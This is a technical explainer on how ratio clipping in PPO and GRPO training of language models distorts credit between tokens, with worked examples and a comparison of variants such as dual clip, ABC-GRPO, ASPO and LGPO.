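# How Ratio Clipping in PPO-Style Training Biases Credit Between Tokens

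## Training a language model on whole-answer rewards

Ratio clipping is a rule in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017 that developers now adapt to train language models to reason. During training, the model answers each problem several times, a checker scores the answers, and the algorithm makes the words of good answers more probable and the words of bad answers less probable. Clipping stops the update for a word once its probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. The cut-off is different for words from good answers and words from bad ones.

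A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. The *policy* is the model's rule for assigning these probabilities, and a *rollout* is one complete answer drawn from it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) maps these terms onto classical reinforcement learning: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. Only the draw of the token is random, which keeps the mathematics short.

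The reward usually comes from a program. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes the one used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained without human-written worked examples. The program compared the final answer with a known one or ran the generated code, and it also checked the format. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards correctness alone, without a format check. In both cases, the model gets a single reward after the last token, with no information about which lines of the working were good. The examples below use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

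### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of the answer's probability times its reward. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many answers. The way round it is an identity from calculus: the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. With the probability back in front, the sum becomes an average over answers drawn from the model, and a sample of answers can estimate it. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient splits up token by token:

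$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_t* the token at position *t*, *y_{<t}* the text before it, π_θ the policy with parameters θ, and *A_t* the advantage. A positive *A_t* pushes the token's log-probability up and a negative *A_t* pushes it down, in proportion to |*A_t*|.

The advantage is the answer's reward minus a baseline. If training used raw rewards of 0 and 1 instead, failed answers would contribute nothing, and training would only make correct answers more likely. Subtracting a baseline makes the 0 negative, so training also lowers the probability of the tokens in failed answers. Both versions give the same gradient on average, because probabilities sum to 1 and adding the same constant to every reward therefore has no average effect. The practical reason to subtract a baseline is that it makes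 the gradient estimate less noisy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### The group advantage and a worked example

PPO in its original form trains a second network to predict the reward to come from each position, and this gives every token its own advantage. For a language model the second network is typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of *G* answers to the same question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

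$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of answer *i* then receives the same *A_i*.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, computed with 1/*G* as in Shen and colleagues, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the two positive values and six negative values sum to zero. Code that divides by *G* − 1 would give +1.62 and −0.54 instead.

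The sizes of the advantages depend on how hard the question is. If only one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* discards such groups. Dividing by the standard deviation is open to dispute because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The advantages in the earlier example would then be +0.75 and −0.25, with the same signs.

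Suppose one of the six failed answers sets up the right equation, solves it correctly for half a page and then makes a mistake in the final multiplication. Before any clipping, every token in the correct half page gets −0.58, the same as the tokens in the mistake. Shen and colleagues call this kind of credit causally coarse, meaning that it treats all steps alike, whatever each contributed.

Coarse credit can still be accurate when averaged over many answers. Suppose both correct answers and three of the six failures open with the same correct equation, word for word, while the other three failures open with a wrong one. Leaving answer length aside, the correct opening receives a total of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, and the wrong opening receives −1.73. The group pushes the correct opening up overall, even though three of its five copies push it down. In general, the average push on a token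 reflects how much that token changes the chance of success, as it should. But the push in any one group is noisy. A sound step that appears only in failed answers, as may well happen on a hard question, gets −0.58 each time, with nothing in that group to offset it.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried finer scoring, using a reward model that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on. This requires a model that can judge steps, while a whole-answer reward can be computed from the answer key alone.

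### Why a batch serves for several updates

Generating rollouts is slow because the model writes long answers one token at a time. Developers therefore often make several updates from each batch, and Lambert gives the usual number as one to four. The original PPO passes over the same data repeatedly, but language-model training often splits the batch into pieces and makes one update on each. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to 256 mathematics prompts at a time and made four updates, each on the answers to 64 of the prompts.

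With either scheme the model changes while the data stay as they were. By the fourth update the answers come from an *old policy* that no longer matches the current one, and the policy gradient above assumes that they match. Importance sampling corrects the mismatch by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a single token this weight is the *importance ratio*:

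$$r_{i,t} = \frac{p_{\text{now}}(i,t)}{p_{\text{old}}(i,t)}$$

*p*_now and *p*_old are the probabilities that the current and the old policy give to token *t* of answer *i*, after the same prompt and preceding text. If a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it and has probability 0.12 now, its ratio is 1.2. Every ratio is 1 on the first update of a batch, except in some training systems where the copy of the model that writes answers can lag behind the copy that learns. In those systems, the two probabilities can differ from the start.

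The correction has two weaknesses. First, if the policies drift apart, some ratios become extreme and a few tokens can dominate the update. Second, the ratio corrects only for the token itself. The current policy might never have written the text leading up to that token, and a full correction would also multiply in the ratios of all the earlier tokens. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) used an objective that also ignores the change in which situations the policy reaches. They showed that it agrees with the true objective to first order at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves one improves the other, but this first-order agreement does not determine how small the step must be.

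### From a constraint to a clip

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the method from that 2015 paper, controls the step size explicitly. In its theory, true performance is at least the approximate objective minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty that the theory recommends would make the steps tiny, so TRPO instead maximises the objective while keeping the average KL divergence within a limit.

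Enforcing the ceiling takes machinery. TRPO approximates the constraint by a quadratic and solves the resulting problem by the conjugate gradient method, at a cost that Shen and colleagues call expensive for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, add that TRPO does not work with some common network designs, among them those that use dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. They wanted comparable stability from ordinary gradient steps, and got it by building the limit into the objective. For a group of answers, with separate lower and upper widths, the clipped objective reads:

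$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}\big(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)A_i\Big)\right]$$

The clip function does not change the ratio between the two limits, and replaces it with the nearer limit outside them. The objective then uses the smaller of two products, the advantage times the original ratio or the advantage times the clipped ratio. A token's term therefore stops changing once the ratio passes a limit in the direction favoured by its advantage. With both clip widths at 0.2, a token sampled at probability 0.10 reaches the upper limit when its probability rises to 0.12 and the lower limit when it falls to 0.08.

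PPO and GRPO as first published use the same ε on both sides of the clipping range, and the 2017 PPO paper suggests 0.2. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, introduced separate widths for the two sides, and *Reasoning Curriculum* trains with them. DAPO also averages over all tokens in the group, while GRPO averages within each answer first, which gives a token in a long answer less weight than one in a short answer. GRPO's full objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, but many reasoning runs omit this penalty.

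Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each and scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Without any limit, the average score was −0.39, which was negative because training on one task ended far below the random policy. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best KL penalty scored 0.74. These tests used small networks to control simulated robots, so they don't show that 0.2 suits a language model. The contributions list in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits one researcher with "a large PPO clipping strategy" that improved GRPO.

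In the closest test on language models, Zhang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a given set by basic arithmetic, with two updates per batch. Training became unstable when they removed the clip from GRPO but kept the ratio as a weight. When they kept the clip and set the weight to 1, almost nothing changed. The clip therefore seems to matter more for stability than the ratio weight does, at least over a couple of updates. It isn't always necessary, since Dr. GRPO stayed stable for 300 steps without one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its smaller updates.

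Clipping can bias credit between tokens only if the ratio moves away from 1, which happens when training reuses batches or learns from stale ones. *DeepSeekMath* includes the clip in its objective, but its run sampled 64 answers per question and made one update per batch, so the ratios were still 1 at each update. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO with one update per batch first improved on Countdown and then collapsed.

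### Entropy

One more quantity runs through the debate over clipping. *Entropy* measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. Suppose only two tokens are possible. At 50% each the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms), the most that two tokens allow. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.06. Pushing up the token that already has 90% therefore lowers entropy, while pushing up the one with 10% raises it, until the two draw level. Training needs some spread, because a group of eight near-identical answers offers little to compare, and a steep fall, known as entropy collapse, leaves the model with hardly any variety to learn from. A rule that halts some pushes and lets others continue can shift entropy even though no term in the objective mentions it.

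Without clipping, the −0.58 advantage on a sound step is noise that updates from other answers can cancel, and the baseline that made it negative does not change the average gradient. Clipping disrupts both properties, because the sign of the advantage now determines which limit applies to a token, and an update that the clip has stopped can no longer cancel others. Zhang and colleagues note that the clipped objective "is already biased" but do not discuss the direction of the bias. The remaining questions are whether clipping adds its own error to credit that is already coarse, and which tokens that error affects.

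## How the clip stops some tokens and reweights the rest

The clipped objective is a sum with one term per token, so its gradient is easiest to find for a single token. For a token with ratio *r* and advantage *A*, the term is

$$L = \min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

The advantage is a fixed number, and so is the old probability inside the ratio. Only the current probability depends on the model's parameters. The identity behind the policy gradient therefore gives ∇r = r ∇log *p*_now. Wherever the minimum is *rA*, the gradient is

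$$\nabla_\theta L = r\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{now}}$$

Wherever the minimum is a limit times *A*, the term is a constant and its gradient is zero.

The sign of the advantage *A* determines which product is smaller. When *A* is positive, the product with the smaller ratio is smaller. Above the upper limit, the clipped ratio is the smaller one, so the gradient is zero, while below the lower limit the original ratio is smaller and the gradient remains. A negative *A* reverses the order, so the gradient is zero below the lower limit and remains above the upper one.

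| | Ratio below 1 − ε_low | Ratio in range | Ratio above 1 + ε_high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive advantage** | *rA* ∇log *p*: a weakened push up | *rA* ∇log *p* | 0 (upper clip) |
| **Negative advantage** | 0 (lower clip) | *rA* ∇log *p* | *rA* ∇log *p*: an enlarged push down |

Zhang and colleagues derive the same two zero cases, as do Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *HTPO*. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version of the rule, in which a token keeps its gradient if its ratio is in range or if *A*(*r* − 1) is zero or negative. That product is positive when the token's probability has moved in the direction the advantage favours, so the clip only stops tokens whose probability has already moved that way.

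Clipping cuts the gradient to zero abruptly instead of tapering it off near the limit. With both clip widths at 0.2 and an advantage of +1.73, the multiplier on ∇log *p* is 2.06 at a ratio of 1.19 and zero at 1.21. For a failed answer with an advantage of −0.58, the multiplier is −0.47 at a ratio of 0.81 and zero at 0.79.

### One token over several updates

Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 in a correct answer with advantage +1.73, and training makes four updates over the whole batch, as the original PPO does. At the first update the ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. Say this update raises the probability to 0.108. The ratio is now above one, as Lambert describes, but at 1.08 it is still well inside the clip range. The second update raises the probability to 0.117. The third begins at a ratio of 1.17, so the token is still unclipped, and its probability rises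 to 0.127. The fourth begins at a ratio of 1.27, which is outside the range, so the token contributes nothing to that update.

The limit of 0.12 did not stop the probability from going higher, because the clip removes a token's gradient only if the ratio is already outside the range when an update starts. An update that starts inside the range can end outside it. The clipped gradient is then zero, so it doesn't pull the probability back as a true constraint would. The probability can even keep rising, because optimisers such as AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues used, apply a running average of recent gradients, and the token's earlier gradients stay in that average for a while. Updates on other tokens can also raise it, since they change the same parameters.

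In language-model runs that split the batch into pieces, each answer gets only one update per batch, so any change in a token's ratio before that update comes from updates on other answers. For a token in the fourth piece, the ratio reflects the updates on the first three pieces, which were made from answers to other prompts. If those updates raised the ratio to 1.25 and the token's advantage is positive, the token loses its only update. The clip therefore filters tokens by how updates on other answers changed their ratios. The common description of the clip, as stopping tokens already trained enough on the batch, fits the original PPO but not this scheme. The clip doesn't affect answers in the first piece, because every ratio there is still 1. That piece is a quarter of the data when there are four pieces, and all of it when there is a single update per batch.

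The limits also reset with each batch, so the clip slows changes in a token's probability without fixing where it ends up. The updated policy becomes the old policy for the next batch, and a token that now has probability 0.12 can rise to 0.144 before the clip stops it. At 20% per batch, a token's probability can rise from 0.10 to above 0.50 in nine batches, or fall to about 0.013, provided the model keeps sampling it.

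### What the bias is measured against

To call the clipped gradient biased, one has to say what the unbiased gradient would be. The natural candidate is the gradient of the true expected reward, but the objective without clipping already differs from that. Yoon and colleagues start from an exact identity for the improvement of a new policy over the old one:

$$J_{\text{now}} - J_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{old}}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-1)\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} r_j\Big]$$

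where *J* is the expected reward and *T* the number of tokens in the answer. The product at the end corrects for how likely the current policy is to write the rest of the answer. PPO and GRPO set it to 1.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) makes the same point starting from the ratio for a whole answer, which is the product of its token ratios. If each token ratio is 1 + δ_t with δ_t small, the product is roughly 1 plus the sum of the δ_t, and the token-level objective keeps only that sum. The approximation gets worse as answers get longer. For 1,000 tokens that each have a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.

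Yoon and colleagues bound the error by 2ξ*T*(*T* − 1)*D*², where ξ is the largest possible reward and *D* is the largest total variation distance between the old and current next-token distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a reward of at most 1, a distance of 0.0001 gives an error of at most 0.02. A distance of 0.001 gives a bound of about 2, which is more than the reward could change, so the bound is no longer useful. Their remedy restores the ratios of the next few tokens. Restoring more of them lowers the bias but raises the variance, because each extra ratio multiplies the noise.

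The useful baseline for the clip is therefore the same token-level objective without clipping. *Clipping bias* here means the clipped gradient minus the gradient of that objective, and the table of cases gives it directly:

$$b = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ \text{stopped}} r_t\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{now}}(t)\Big]$$

Every push in this sum would have moved a token further from its old probability, so leaving the sum out shifts the gradient back towards the old policy. An upper clip at 1.2 removes pushes larger than 1.2|*A*| on the log-probability, while a lower clip at 0.8 removes pushes smaller than 0.8|*A*|.

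Under this definition, removing the bias may or may not bring training closer to the true objective, because the clip also keeps the policies closer together, which reduces the error of the token-level objective. Yoon and colleagues argue that trust regions in general limit the bias of the local objective as well as stabilising training.

When the same token occurs in both good and bad answers, the clip can reverse the total push on it or make that push larger. In the earlier group of eight answers, a correct opening appears in both correct answers, at +1.73 each, and in three failures, at −0.58 each. All five copies follow the same text, so they share one ratio. While that ratio is in range, the total push is *r* × 1.73, upwards. If updates on other prompts have raised the ratio to 1.25, the clip removes the push from the two positive copies and leaves it on the three negative ones. The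 total is then −2.17, where the unclipped objective would give +2.17. At a ratio of 0.75, the clip removes the push from the negative copies instead, and the total rises from +1.30 to +2.60. In both cases, the remaining push moves the token's probability back towards its old value.

### Penalties with no upper bound

The ratio *r* multiplies the push from every token that keeps a gradient. Yao and colleagues observe that a larger ratio means a larger push whether the advantage is positive or negative. Under GRPO, all tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the multipliers of the tokens that keep a gradient after clipping differ only in *r*.

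A token in a failed answer might have had probability 0.01 when the old policy wrote it, and updates on other answers might since have raised it to 0.40, making the ratio 40. The clip does not apply, because the advantage is negative and the ratio is above the range. The multiplier on ∇log *p* is therefore 40 × −0.58, or about −23. The push on the token's raw score grows by less than the ratio, because log-probability responds less to a change in the raw score as the token becomes more probable. That push is about 24 times what it would have been at the old probability.

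The weight of 40 is correct for importance sampling. In a hundred visits to this position, the old policy would write the token once and the current policy forty times, so the one sample has to count forty times. But this weight gives the update high variance, because a single noisy score on a single answer then dominates it.

Two game and robotics projects met this problem before language-model training did. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) put an upper bound of 1 + β on the ratio for negative advantages. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the version that lasted, dual-clip PPO. For negative advantages it replaces the clipped term with

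$$\max\Big(\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A\big),\ cA\Big),\qquad c>1$$

Once the ratio passes *c*, the term is the constant *cA* and its gradient is zero. Dual clip therefore limits the penalty by removing it above *c*. With *c* = 3, a ratio of 2.9 gives a push of 2.9|*A*| and a ratio of 3.1 gives none. In an ablation in *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), a game environment for reinforcement learning, dual clip performed slightly better than plain PPO. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses it with GRPO to train agents that operate web pages, because a token with low probability under the rollout policy could otherwise make an arbitrarily large contribution.

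Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, argue that the gap matters more under GRPO than under PPO. PPO's second network, which scores each token separately, would seldom give a useful token a large negative advantage, whereas GRPO gives one to every token of a failed answer, useful or not. Their method, ABC-GRPO, drops the outer minimum and always multiplies the advantage by the clipped ratio. With all clip widths at 0.2, any token whose ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2 has zero gradient, whatever the sign of its advantage. Because the gradient at high ratios is zero by Liu and Chen's own derivation, their description of the penalty there as capped at 1.2 times the advantage is true only of the value of the loss. In the example of the shared opening at a ratio of 1.25, GRPO would reverse the credit, while ABC-GRPO would remove it by discarding all five copies.

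Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, was trained on mathematics problems with four updates per batch. It was then tested on 100 competition problems, with 64 answers sampled for each. Mean accuracy is the share of all answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Setting | Mean accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Entropy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
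| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 | 0.036 |
| Dual clip, *c* = 3 | 34.5 | 61.7 | 0.032 |
| Extra stop for positive advantages below 0.8 only | 32.6 | 61.9 | – |
| Extra stop for negative advantages above 1.2 only | 37.7 | 67.2 | – |
| ABC-GRPO (both extra stops) | 38.3 | 70.3 | 0.39 |
| ABC-GRPO, negative-advantage stop moved to 1.3 | 33.7 | – | 0.045 |
| ABC-GRPO, positive-advantage stop moved to 0.7 | 30.6 | – | 0.776 |

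Stopping enlarged penalties accounts for most of the gain over GRPO. The advantage over DAPO, which scored 36.5 in mean accuracy, was not statistically significant. Liu and Chen attribute the result to a few tokens with extreme ratios, which they think were enough to collapse entropy. The average ratio in training was 1.0002 and only 0.215% of tokens exceeded 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40.5.

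Liu and Chen's results don't fit that explanation well. Dual clip with *c* = 3 removes every penalty with a ratio above 3, including the one at 40, but it left accuracy and entropy at GRPO's levels. Moving the stop from 1.2 to 1.3 also lost the whole gain, although 1.3 is far stricter than 3. Liu and Chen conclude that the cap must be finite but that its value doesn't matter, whereas their results suggest that the value does matter. Either the tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 1.3 account for nearly all of the effect, or training runs vary considerably by chance. Chance is hard to rule out because they trained with one random seed, and most other settings they tried, including 0.1 on all four limits, diverged before training finished. Their significance tests compare models across test problems, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

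### Small weights on lagging tokens

The opposite corner of the case table covers tokens from correct answers that have become less probable since the model wrote them. Their advantage is positive and the clip doesn't affect them, but their ratio is below 1, so the update raises their probability only weakly. In *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, which gets a weight of 1/9. A token whose probability has risen by 15% gets a weight of 1.15. They describe this as a rich-get-richer pattern, in which training reinforces tokens that are already ahead and neglects those that need to catch up. They see no such mismatch for negative advantages, because there the weight falls as the probability falls.

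ASPO (asymmetric importance sampling policy optimisation) keeps GRPO's clip but changes the weight for positive advantages from *r* to 1/*r*, so a token whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 now has a weight of 9. Because 1/*r* can become very large, ASPO also uses CISPO's soft cap, which holds the weight at a limit but keeps the gradient. Without the cap, the gradient spiked in size during training.

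Wang and colleagues argue that the ratio has lost its original purpose. In classical PPO it corrected an advantage that belonged to one action, but under GRPO the advantage belongs to the whole answer, and they say the ratio only divides that shared score among the tokens. However, a shared advantage still tracks each token's effect on average, and the ratio still corrects for how often the token is sampled, which weakens their argument. For example, if a token has probability 0.9 under the old policy and 0.1 under the current one, the old policy would write it about ninety times in a hundred visits and the current policy about ten. Weighting the ninety samples by 1/9 makes them count as ten, while ASPO's weight of 9 would make them count as 810. ASPO therefore departs from the token-level objective on purpose, and the case for it has to rest on its results.

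ASPO's gains over GRPO are fairly consistent. On six mathematics benchmarks, ASPO averaged 65.0 against GRPO's 61.6 with Qwen3-4B, 65.7 against 63.3 with an eight-billion-parameter model, and 71.8 against 68.8 with a thirty-billion-parameter model. On two coding benchmarks, the four-billion model scored 41.6 with ASPO and 38.7 with GRPO. Entropy also fell more slowly with ASPO. But two simpler changes achieved much of the mathematics gain with Qwen3-4B. The model averaged 63.5 when Wang and colleagues set every ratio weight to 1 and kept the clip, and 64.0 when they gave all tokens of a correct answer that answer's mean ratio. Removing the weights therefore accounted for 1.9 of the 3.4 points, and inverting them, as ASPO does, added the other 1.5.

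The next table compares the multiplier that each method applies to *A* ∇log *p*, with clip widths of 0.2 and *c* = 3.

| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO | Dual clip | ABC-GRPO | ASPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2, unless the soft cap is lower |
| Positive | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
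| Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | limited by a dual clip |

The first row is a problem for both accounts, because ABC-GRPO discards a lagging token from a correct answer and ASPO quadruples GRPO's push on it, yet both report clear gains over GRPO. *Directional-Clamp PPO* (Karpel, 2025) penalises every ratio that has moved well against its advantage, so it strengthens the pull back in the first row and also in the last two, where ABC-GRPO removes it. It beat PPO, but on simulated robot tasks rather than language models. ABC-GRPO and ASPO are also hard to compare, since they started from different versions of Qwen3-4B and only ASPO's runs state an explicit KL penalty. Still, if opposite treatments of the same tokens both help, those tokens are probably not the source of the gains. Liu and Chen's ablation doesn't settle the question either, since discarding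 the lagging tokens lowered GRPO's mean accuracy by 1.9 points but raised it by 0.6 once the stop on enlarged penalties was in place.

### Removing the weight or the clip

Setting the weights on all unclipped tokens to 1 removes both the unbounded penalty and the neglect of lagging tokens. If those weights did serious damage, this change should improve training. Wang and colleagues gained 1.9 points from it. Zhang and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to GRPO in their Countdown runs, and they found the same with DAPO and with GSPO, a variant that computes a single ratio for each answer. At two to four updates per batch, the weights seem secondary.

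Removing the clip, however, made GRPO unstable. In both runs of a similar objective with neither clip nor weights, training collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps unless Zhang and colleagues added a strong KL penalty. Dr. GRPO stayed stable for all 300 steps, ending at a reward of 0.74 with both the clip and the weights, 0.71 without the weights and 0.73 without the clip. Its updates are smaller than GRPO's. When one answer in eight is correct, Dr. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +0.88, while GRPO gives it +2.65. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether Dr. GRPO would stay stable in longer runs or on other tasks.

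The clip's benefit is easiest to separate from its bias in the runs with one update per batch, where the clip never acts and the clipping bias is exactly zero. In these runs, GRPO still collapsed within 800 steps on Countdown, and it deteriorated late in training on mathematics problems with a smaller model. A weak KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. Neither clipping bias nor stale data can have caused these failures, because the clip never acted and each update used answers from the current policy. In the two-update runs, the clip therefore seems to slow the model's overall drift as well as protect against old samples. The comparison is imperfect because each update in the one-update runs also used twice as much data.

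Zhang and colleagues then replaced the clip with a different brake. Their method, likelihood-gated policy optimisation (LGPO), has no ratios. It skips any answer whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15 under the current policy, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. The reasoning is that a given change in probability disturbs the policy most near 0 and 1. To change a probability *p* by a small amount δ, the KL divergence has to grow by at least about

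$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

A change of 0.01 costs 0.0002 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.005 at *p* = 0.99, or 25 times as much.

LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch. With the usual four updates, it averaged 26.0 on four mathematics benchmarks against GRPO's 25.5 for one model, and 34.0 against 33.0 for another. Its stability depends on which answers it skips. Training collapsed within 100 steps when it skipped the same share at random, and training also collapsed when it skipped only the high-probability answers with positive advantages.

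LGPO's rule ignores the sign of the advantage, so training can evidently be stable without a cut-off that depends on the sign. But LGPO is still biased, because it can leave out more tokens from failed answers than from successful ones. On Countdown, it left out 24.7% of all tokens, compared with 1.6% for GSPO's clip. Of the tokens LGPO left out, 45.1% had negative advantages, 6.1% had positive ones, and the rest had zero.

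For GRPO at two updates per batch, then, the clip is worth using despite its bias. None of these runs measures how much the bias hurts training, because none keeps the policies equally close while letting every token contribute. The closest evidence comes from runs with sixteen updates per batch, where the data become much staler. GRPO ended at a reward of 0.66 and LGPO at 0.76, and adding the clipped ratio objective to LGPO's rule lowered its reward to 0.70. That result comes from one untuned run, and the addition brought back the ratio weights along with the clip, so either may have caused the drop.

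## Which tokens reach the limits first

The distortion in credit depends on which tokens the clip stops, and a token's starting probability largely determines how soon the clip stops it. Both limits are percentages of the token's old probability, but training changes the *logits*, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. The same change in a logit changes a rare token's probability by a larger percentage than a common token's.

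### The distance to each limit

A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole vocabulary. Suppose a token starts at probability *p* and its own logit changes by Δ while all other logits stay fixed. Its importance ratio becomes

$$r = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\Delta}}$$

Setting *r* to each limit and solving for Δ gives the change that brings the token there:

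$$\Delta_{\text{upper}} = \ln\frac{(1+\varepsilon)(1-p)}{1-(1+\varepsilon)p},\qquad \Delta_{\text{lower}} = \ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}{1-(1-\varepsilon)p}$$

The table uses a clip width of 0.2 on both sides.

| Old probability | Probability at upper limit | Logit change | Probability at lower limit | Logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | +0.18 | 0.008 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | +0.41 | 0.40 | −0.41 |
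| 0.8 | 0.96 | +1.79 | 0.64 | −0.81 |
| 0.9 | out of reach | – | 0.72 | −1.25 |

For a rare token, the denominator stays close to 1, so the ratio is roughly e^Δ and reaches the upper limit when Δ is about ln 1.2, or 0.18. For a common token, the numerator and denominator grow together, so the ratio rises slowly. A token with probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.833, can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Every token can reach the lower limit. Measured in Δ, the two limits are equally far away at a probability of exactly 0.5, while rarer tokens are closer to the upper limit and more common ones are closer to the lower.

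In a correct answer, clipping never stops the rise of a token that the model already gave a probability of 90%, however often training reinforces it, but it stops a 1% token after a rise of 0.002 in probability. In a failed answer, clipping can stop both tokens from falling further, though the 90% token must first lose 0.18 in probability.

The logits of rare tokens also move faster. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 for a token at probability 0.01 and 0.2 for a token at 0.8. An equally weighted update therefore moves the rare token's logit about five times as far. If those starting rates held, the token at 0.8 would need about 48 times as many small steps as the rare token to reach the upper limit. In practice it needs more, because its gradient shrinks as its probability rises.

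This second effect matters most when training passes over the same answers repeatedly, while the first applies even when each answer gets only one update. For example, if earlier updates on other answers raise three tokens' logits by 0.2 each, the ratio becomes 1.22 for the token with probability 0.01, 1.10 for the one at 0.5 and 1.04 for the one at 0.8, so only the rare token crosses the limit.

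Numerical noise can have a similar effect. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, even from identical parameters. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared these probabilities for a 30-billion-parameter model. For low-probability tokens, the ratio between them varied widely, while the absolute difference varied much less. Some rare tokens can therefore start a batch near or beyond a limit.

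Measurements suggest that most tokens stopped by the clip are rare, even though the model seldom samples rare tokens. In a GRPO run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qi and colleagues found that the stopped tokens typically had old probabilities below 0.15 and were often at positions with high entropy. These results combine tokens stopped by the upper and lower clips.

### The words that clipping stops

Three groups have studied which tokens get clipped, and all three argue that clipping interferes with reasoning. Their lists of tokens differ, however, and only two of the groups analyze correct and incorrect answers separately.

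Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and, at step 50, listed the 50 tokens clipped most often at each limit. In correct answers, with the upper limit at 1.28, these included "the", "1", "+", "Let", "We", "Wait", "Next", "Since", "Instead" and the marker that opens a formula. In failed answers, with the lower limit at 0.8, they included the same marker, "the", "a", "of", commas and digits, as well as "However", "Thus", "So", "Wait" and "Since". Qi and colleagues conclude that clipping blocks helpful reinforcement in correct answers and necessary suppression in failed ones. MiniMax, the company behind CISPO, had earlier observed something similar about reflective words.

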